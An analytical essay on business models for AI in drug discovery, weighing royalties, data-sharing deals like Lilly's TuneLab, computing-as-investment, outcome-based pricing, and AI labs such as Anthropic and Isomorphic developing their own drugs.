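Lilly supplies AI to companies with little cash and doesn't ask for a royalty. In September 2025 it launched TuneLab, which gives selected biotech companies access to models trained on Lilly's research. Eli Lilly's *Lilly launches TuneLab platform* (2025) puts the cost of producing the underlying data at over $1 billion. The data cover hundreds of thousands of molecules, including how the body handles them and whether they are safe, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Lilly Launches AI Drug-Discovery Platform for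 Biotech Partners*.

In return, the biotech companies contribute training data without handing over their files. TuneLab uses federated learning, in which each company trains the model on its own computers and, according to BiopharmaTrend, sends back only encrypted adjustments to the model. The shared model can improve from many companies' experiments while each company keeps its results private.

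Data have a great advantage over royalties as payment because they are available immediately and can be useful even if the drug fails and the royalty is worthless. For example, a measurement showing that a molecule damages liver cells can improve a safety model, which Lilly can then use in its own research. Lilly can also afford to wait for returns. The Irish Times' *Eli Lilly deploys weight-loss cash on ‘App Store’ for scientists* (2026) links its AI work with small biotech companies to the money from its weight-loss drugs.

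OpenAI could make a similar offer, which might be better than a royalty because sparse data is a major limit on the models. Biotech companies might hesitate to improve a model that OpenAI also sells to their competitors, but TuneLab's partners also help a competitor, and they get access to Lilly's data in exchange.

TuneLab also makes OpenAI's proposal less attractive to start-ups. If Lilly accepts it into the program, a start-up that can't afford AI could get useful models without giving up a share of its future sales.

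### What OpenAI would have to contribute

The comparison with King leaves out co-authorship. King wrote *The Talisman* with Peter Straub, and co-authors normally share a book's earnings. Novartis's and Lilly's deals are more like co-authorship than like buying a word processor. Even rich drug companies will give up a percentage of sales to a partner that does part of the discovery or brings a promising molecule.

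OpenAI would probably need to do the same to get royalties from large drugmakers. It could use its models to choose a target and design molecules, pay laboratories to test them, and offer the best one to a drugmaker. It would need biologists and chemists, whom it could hire directly or bring in by buying biotech firms, as AI companies have begun to do. It would also have to pay for many projects that produced nothing. Insilico spent $81.4 million on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue of $56.2 million.

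Altman's suggestion lies between selling software and discovering drugs. OpenAI would pay for the computing and would lose that money if the project failed, but the drug company would choose the problem, run the experiments and own the molecule. A large drugmaker could buy the same computing itself, but a start-up might accept the offer if it had no cheaper source of money, as some of Schrödinger's start-up customers seem to have done.

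A start-up that is short of cash could instead sell shares to investors and spend the proceeds on whichever model was best. To be chosen, OpenAI would have to offer better terms than the investors, or a model that the start-up couldn't get elsewhere.

### Rival and open models

The value of OpenAI's model to a customer depends on how much better it is than the best alternative. Suppose the alternative is free, and the choice of model affects only the chance of approval. The highest royalty a company should accept is then:

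*highest royalty = profit margin × (1 − chance with the alternative ÷ chance with OpenAI's model)*

The table assumes a 30% profit margin and a drug that has a 12% chance of approval with OpenAI's model.

| Chance of approval with the best free alternative | Highest acceptable royalty |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5% |
| 11% | 2.5% |
| 11.8% | 0.5% |
| 12% | 0% |

OpenAI's model is equally good in every row, but the acceptable royalty falls to zero as the alternative becomes just as good. If the alternative costs money, OpenAI can ask for somewhat more. The effect of alternatives on the royalty is a better objection to the proposal than Albergotti's claim that the models are inaccurate, because it applies even to a very accurate model.

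A biotech company could also turn down a royalty deal and pay OpenAI's ordinary fee for a general model that scored nearly as well as GPT-Rosalind on most of the published tests. It would then keep all of its sales revenue. OpenAI could reserve its best biology model for royalty partners, but it would lose fees from everyone else and make it easier for Google and Anthropic to win those customers.

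Drug companies can also download an open model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own data. BioPharma Dive's *Why today’s leading drug developers are fine-tuning open models* (2026) presents this as the choice of leading companies, but it is a sponsored article, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is. The appeal is that a company can run such a model on its own computers without sending secret data to a supplier.

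Small models may be good enough for some of this work. Insilico Medicine and the AI company Liquid AI trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough for a drug company to run itself. Insilico reports that the model matched or beat the best existing systems at planning how to make a molecule and at several other chemistry tasks. These are the developer's own results, and planning how to make a molecule is much easier than predicting whether a drug will help patients.

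Insilico also lets customers use some of its chemistry tools through other companies' software, including Anthropic's Claude Code. A researcher can ask in ordinary language for a molecule to be analyzed, and Insilico's tools do the specialized calculations. In Anthropic's protein experiment, Claude similarly ran open-source design programs. If the general model mainly passes requests to such tools, customers can switch models and keep the tools, so the supplier of a scarce tool or dataset is in a better position to ask for a royalty than the supplier of the general model.

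### Proving that a drug came from a model

A royalty also requires a way to tell which drugs it covers. Insilico can point to the molecules it licensed to Lilly, but a language model's contribution may be much less clear. Suppose a scientist asks GPT-Rosalind for possible targets and picks the fourth of ten suggestions, partly because she remembers a paper about it. She designs molecules with an open model, and a chemist changes the best one to make it safer. OpenAI could tell from its records that GPT-Rosalind had named the target, but not whether the scientist would have chosen it anyway.

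US courts have held that only a human can be an inventor under patent law, so OpenAI couldn't claim part of a drug's patent just because its model had suggested the molecule. Any right to a royalty would have to come from a contract.

If the contract covered only drugs "discovered with" the model, the customer would control much of the evidence. It could get an idea from GPT-Rosalind, repeat the work with a downloaded model that left no record outside the company, and credit the downloaded model. Even an honest company could have trouble working out where the decisive idea came from several years later, especially if the scientists had left.

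OpenAI could ask for the right to inspect the customer's research records, but drug companies guard those closely. Schrödinger, which sells software and also develops drugs, has a firewall policy to keep its customers' and partners' information confidential and separate. OpenAI would need similar protections, but the more strictly it kept its staff away from customers' work, the harder it would be to check whether it was owed a royalty.

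A contract could avoid the dispute by naming the targets at the start. For example, OpenAI might receive 0.4% of sales of any drug that targets one of three listed proteins and that the drugmaker takes into human trials within seven years. Nobody would then have to prove that the model had helped. But OpenAI would be paid even if the model hadn't helped, which is an old complaint about reach-through royalties. The drugmaker could also leave its most promising target off the list and study it with a model it pays for by the token.

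## OpenAI as an investor in drug development

Many of these difficulties arise because OpenAI would be claiming part of a drug on the grounds that a customer had used its model. An investor's claim is simpler. If OpenAI put computing power into a named project and risked losing that investment, the two sides could agree on its share at the start, and nobody would have to prove later which idea came from which model. Altman was referring to this arrangement when he said that OpenAI might sometimes act as an investor.

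### Computing as capital

His idea makes the most sense for a project that is worth doing but its owner can't afford. Suppose a small biotech company wants to use $2 million worth of AI to choose a target and design molecules, but has no cash to spare. A venture fund could supply the money, but its partners may not know whether that much computing would help. OpenAI may be a better judge, because it has seen what its models, including unreleased ones, can do on similar work.

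OpenAI would need a royalty of about 4.3% to break even on the earlier example drug if it invested at the start of discovery and counted the computing at full price. If it had spare computers and the work cost it only $800,000, it would need 1.7%.

On these terms, OpenAI would be more like a publisher that pays Stephen King an advance than like the maker of Word. The publisher loses money if the book fails, and authors accept that it takes a large share of the revenue if the book sells.

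The argument gets weaker as the computing bill grows. A royalty on an ordinary drug couldn't repay billions of dollars of computing, even if OpenAI asked for a larger share. If OpenAI owned the whole drug, the expected profits would be worth only about $14 million at the start of discovery, assuming a 30% margin. The expected cost of the trials is about $3.5 million in today's money, which leaves under $11 million for computing and laboratory work. A $1 billion computing bill would use up the amount left from more than 90 such projects.

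AI would have to be much better to help enough. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases* reports Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan's forecast that new models could cut development from twelve years to seven or eight and double the success rate from 8% to 16%. Those improvements would roughly triple the value of the example drug's profits, to about $43 million.

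A single drug would need good odds of approval and very high sales to repay $1 billion. If a drug entering phase 1 had an even chance of approval, it would have to sell about $4.2 billion a year for half of its profits to be worth $1 billion, before subtracting the cost of trials. A small royalty can make sense even if the AI is only slightly useful, but Altman's version needs models that are far better at predicting which drugs will help patients. Albergotti's doubts about accuracy are therefore a stronger objection to Altman's version than to the one he criticized.

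### How other investors share the risk

Biotech companies already have several ways to get someone else to pay for research. The table shows typical terms, which vary a lot from deal to deal.

| Investor | What it provides | What it risks | Who controls the program | When it gets money back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venture fund | Cash, in return for shares | Its whole stake | The company, usually with investors on its board | When someone buys the company or its shares, often before any approval |
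| Co-development partner | An agreed part of the costs as they arise | What it has spent so far | Both companies | After launch, as a share of profits |
| Buyer of a royalty on an approved drug | Cash | Disappointing sales | The company selling the drug | Almost immediately |
| OpenAI, in Altman's version | Computing | The cost of the computing | Probably the drug company | After launch |

OpenAI would take a venture fund's risk but be paid like a royalty buyer. Royalty Pharma could accept 3% of Zoryve's sales because the drug was already on the market. A venture fund invests much earlier, but it can get paid when a larger company buys the start-up. Atlas Venture, for example, backed the biotech company Mithril Medicine, which Anthropic bought in July 2026, before any of Mithril's drugs had reached human trials. OpenAI could also get paid through an acquisition if it took shares instead of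 a royalty, as Schrödinger did with Nimbus.

Co-development also lets a partner stop paying when the results are bad. At the average trial costs used earlier, a partner paying half would owe $2 million for phase 1 and another $6.5 million only if the drug went on to phase 2. OpenAI would not have this protection if it paid a large computing bill at the start of discovery, because it would have spent the money before anyone had tested the idea in a laboratory.

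OpenAI could get some of that protection by supplying the computing in stages. In the $2 million example, it might provide $500,000 worth at first and the other $1.5 million only if laboratory tests supported the target. If the chance of that were 50%, the expected cost would fall to $1.25 million and the break-even royalty would fall from 4.3% to about 2.7%. OpenAI would need biologists to judge the test results, which the drug company would have to share.

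### Whether drug developers are short of computing

Investors normally provide cash, which a company can spend on whatever it needs. Computing is worth as much as cash only if the company would have bought that much computing anyway. A start-up given $5 million in cash might spend $1 million on AI and the rest on chemists and animal studies. The same amount in computing would be worth little more than $1 million to it.

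Some important drug-discovery work needs little computing. Anthropic allowed Claude up to 2,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips per target in its protein-binder experiment when Claude worked on one target at a time. That equals about 100 chips running for a day and matches the $10,000 budget per target mentioned earlier. At that price, $1 billion would pay for design work on 100,000 targets, five times the number of protein-coding genes in humans. The laboratory tests then took weeks. Anthropic also wrote that many parts of speeding up drug development "have more to do with policy and operational bottlenecks" than with better science.

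This comparison leaves out the cost of running Claude, and teams of AI agents can cost much more to run. The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* mentions a developer whose hundred agents used $1.3 million worth of OpenAI tokens in 30 days. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for about 6,400 agents working for a year. A project of that size is conceivable, but the agents would soon need new experimental results, which would also cost money.

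Altman may have been thinking of something more ambitious, such as training a model of how whole cells behave, which could use a great deal of computing. Such a model would help with many drugs, so it would make more sense for OpenAI to fund it and charge everyone who used it than to recover the cost from one company's drug.

Start-ups with well-known founders can also raise cash. In July, *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was in talks to raise $200 million for a drug-discovery company with no name or product. Others may find it harder. *Milestone Monday* (Eluri, 2026) reports that investors are no longer willing to back anything labeled AI and are moving toward companies with drugs already in trials. OpenAI's offer would be most useful to the start-ups these investors turn down, so OpenAI would have to work out which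 ones the investors were wrong to reject.

### Whether OpenAI can wait

Friar wanted new sources of income partly to keep paying for computing. A royalty is badly suited to that purpose because, even if everything went well, a drug from a project that began discovery now would launch around 2040.

OpenAI could afford a modest program. Putting $100 million a year into such projects would take less than 0.5% of the more than $20 billion in annualized revenue that Friar reported for 2025. By the time the first drug launched, OpenAI would have put in about $1.35 billion.

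But even a successful program of this size would barely affect OpenAI's finances. To earn a 10% return, each year's $100 million investment would have to bring in about $53 million a year for 12 years, starting when the drugs launched. In the early 2050s, with 12 years' worth of projects paying at once, OpenAI would receive around $640 million a year, about 3% of its 2025 revenue.

A program ten times as large would eventually matter more, but it would use $1 billion worth of computing a year that OpenAI could otherwise sell or use to train models. This is a lot to tie up for a company that, in The Daily Upside's words, faces a "long path to profitability". Selling the royalties once drugs reached phase 3 would bring in the money sooner, but on the timetable given earlier, OpenAI would still wait almost ten years from the start of discovery.

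### How OpenAI has charged since February

OpenAI has so far charged for its life-science models in the ordinary way. GPT-Rosalind was effectively free during the preview that began in April because its use didn't count against customers' credits or tokens, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Rosalind for Life Sciences Research*. The preview ended on 11 September, and OpenAI began charging its published prices on 5 October.

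华尔街见闻's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives those prices as $5 per million tokens the model reads and $25 per million it writes. Rereading recently processed text costs 50 cents per million tokens. At the full prices, a large analysis that read 100 million tokens of papers and data and wrote 10 million would cost about $750. A company could run more than 600 of these for $500,000, an amount few biotech companies would need an investor's help to pay.

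OpenAI has since added a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, at different rates. Its safety report on the new generation, *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), is dated 30 October.

The terms of access are strict, but mostly about safety. Organizations have to apply, and OpenAI reviews their proposed research. There are two tiers with different safeguards, Discovery for everyday scientific work and Research for more advanced biology. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, customers can build internal tools with the model but can't put it in products they sell to others. The page refers customers to the published rates and their own agreements with OpenAI for prices, and doesn't mention a royalty. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on these customers' data, so it isn't asking for data in exchange for access either, unlike Lilly, which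 does so with TuneLab.

OpenAI offers a subsidy to some of the scientists Weil had in mind, who can't afford the computing they need. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic labs on 15 October. The help page limits eligibility to labs at US universities.

The terms of the larger partnerships are harder to establish. OpenAI and Novo Nordisk haven't disclosed the structure of their April deal, so it could include a share of sales. In June, OpenAI named Novo as a user of GPT-Rosalind, which suggests that at least part of the relationship is an ordinary software arrangement. In September, Novo also announced a collaboration with Anthropic, again without disclosing the financial terms. Novo will test Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers, on selected research and development tasks, according to Jensen (2026), in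 *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*.

If OpenAI had a royalty on drugs discovered with its model, Novo's use of Claude would make it harder to say which drugs qualified. Novo can also raise money cheaply, so on the earlier figures it would be better off paying a fee than a royalty. Both points make a royalty less likely, though they are only indirect evidence.

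As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a royalty agreement on any drug. It may have signed one privately, and ten months is a short time to negotiate a new kind of contract. But OpenAI chose to charge by the token for GPT-Rosalind, the product for which a royalty would make the most sense.

### Paying only for results

OpenAI has reportedly adopted another idea from Friar's list, outcome-based pricing, though not for drugs. In August, The Information reported that some of OpenAI's largest customers pay only when the AI completes a job, such as handling a customer-support conversation from start to finish. OpenAI hasn't announced the arrangement, and The Next Web notes that the prices, terms and customer names are unknown.

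Customer support suits this kind of pricing because both sides can quickly tell whether the AI succeeded. Intercom, which sells customer-support software, charges 99 cents for each conversation its AI resolves. Zendesk, a competitor, uses a language model to confirm within 72 hours that a problem has been solved.

The seller has to charge enough for its successes to cover its failures. If an attempt costs 50 cents and half of attempts succeed, the break-even price is $1 per success. Similarly, if OpenAI supplied $500,000 worth of AI for a drug entering phase 1 with a 10% chance of approval, it would need $5 million on approval to break even, or $10.7 million with a 10% annual return over an eight-year wait. A successful drug company could probably afford this, and unlike a royalty, the bill wouldn't grow with sales.

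OpenAI could also tie its payment to a result that arrives sooner. In Anthropic's experiment, Mythos Preview's designs bound their targets 35% of the time when the model worked on one target per session. With 30 designs and $10,000 of computing per target, the specialized models cost about $950 per design that bound. A supplier could charge a fixed price per confirmed binder and be paid within weeks. This would share some of the risk, as Friar wanted, without tying the price to a drug's eventual sales. But the customer would pay for a binder even if the target turned out to be wrong.

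### Anthropic's purchases and its own drugs

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI by starting to develop drugs itself. In April it bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up that had been working in secret, for a reported $400 million in stock (Ellis-Taitt, 2026, *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*).

Anthropic's second purchase, Mithril Medicine, had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger. Anthropic bought the company in July for an undisclosed price but didn't announce the purchase until 27 October, so accounts give different dates. Tranbarger used Claude to coordinate experiments at 11 outside laboratories and took a treatment from an idea to results in mice in under 18 months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026).

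Mithril was working on two rare inherited muscle diseases in which muscle cells lose their connection to the tissue around them. Its treatment is an antibody that attaches to the muscle cell at one end and the surrounding structure at the other, linking the two.

The mouse results are encouraging but very early. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the study, compared with one on the highest dose. If the highest-dose group also had eight mice, chance alone would produce a difference at least this favorable to the drug about one time in seven. Human trials could start in late 2028 at the earliest, according to 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*.

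Anthropic hasn't presented its drug programs mainly as a way to make money. The Decoder reports that it plans to work on neglected diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and to focus on the stages before human trials. Anthropic also expects to build better models by learning where drug development gets stuck, and for that it wants to "get deeply involved in real drug programs" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*). Because these programs could be worthwhile for Anthropic even if they never earned back their cost, they don't show that owning drugs is a good investment.

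Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) also describes work with six outside organizations, where some of the gains are easy to measure without waiting for a drug. At Enveda, a biotech company, Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents and found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus seven they had missed. People spent under three hours on the review, down from more than 25. A customer can see that value right away, so an ordinary fee works well.

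Another of the six, the investment firm The Column Group, is testing whether cheaper and faster discovery would persuade investors to back riskier ideas. It is setting up a company called Pleiades to run many drug programs with a small staff. If this works, AI would reduce the capital a biotech company needs, and so reduce its need for an investor like OpenAI.

### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet founded in 2021, combines AI research with its own drug development on a much larger scale. Its drug-design software builds on the work behind AlphaFold. The company raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November, or $7.7 billion in all, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

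These investors are taking the kind of long-term risk Altman described, but they are buying shares in a whole company. Isomorphic Labs (2026) plans to spend the new money on models, drug candidates, and the staff and systems needed to run trials, so computing is only part of the expense. The investors also have a stake in all of its drugs and can sell their shares if the company goes public or someone buys it.

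Isomorphic has its own programs in cancer and immune diseases, as well as programs with drug companies. Two days after the funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a research collaboration with the US drugmaker Merck & Co., known as MSD in much of the world. Isomorphic will design small molecules for a type of cancer, and MSD will contribute data, then develop and sell any resulting drugs. Isomorphic will get an upfront payment and could receive milestone payments and royalties, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026).

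Like Insilico, Isomorphic would earn its royalties by designing the molecules, not by supplying software.

Isomorphic's funding hasn't made drug development quick, though. The company first aimed to start human trials of a drug by the end of 2025, then delayed that goal to the end of 2026. When it announced the November funding, five years after it was founded, its results were still preclinical.

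### Owning the drug instead of negotiating a share

A company that owns a drug doesn't have to agree on a royalty for using its own AI, inspect a customer's records, or prove that its model helped. It also owes no royalty that would discourage it from running further trials.

In exchange, the owner has to pay for everything else. At the trial costs and success rates used earlier, it would spend about $160 million on trials for each approved drug, most of it on drugs that failed. It would also need people who can run trials, deal with regulators and manufacture medicines. A company that supplied $500,000 worth of AI in return for a royalty would risk only the cost of that AI.

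Owners can limit the risk by selling early. Nimbus sold zasocitinib before phase 3, and Anthropic could sell a promising drug to a company with experience running trials. Anthropic would still have to negotiate over the drug's value, but it would have data from animals or patients to support its price. The buyer would also need Anthropic's permission to develop the drug, whereas a customer that disliked OpenAI's royalty could use another model.

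An AI company that develops drugs may also worry its customers, who send it confidential research. eMarketer's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* raises the possibility that Anthropic will compete with drugmakers, although its focus on neglected diseases makes this less of a problem for now. Novo, a large customer, still signed its deal with Anthropic in September, after Anthropic announced that it would develop drugs.
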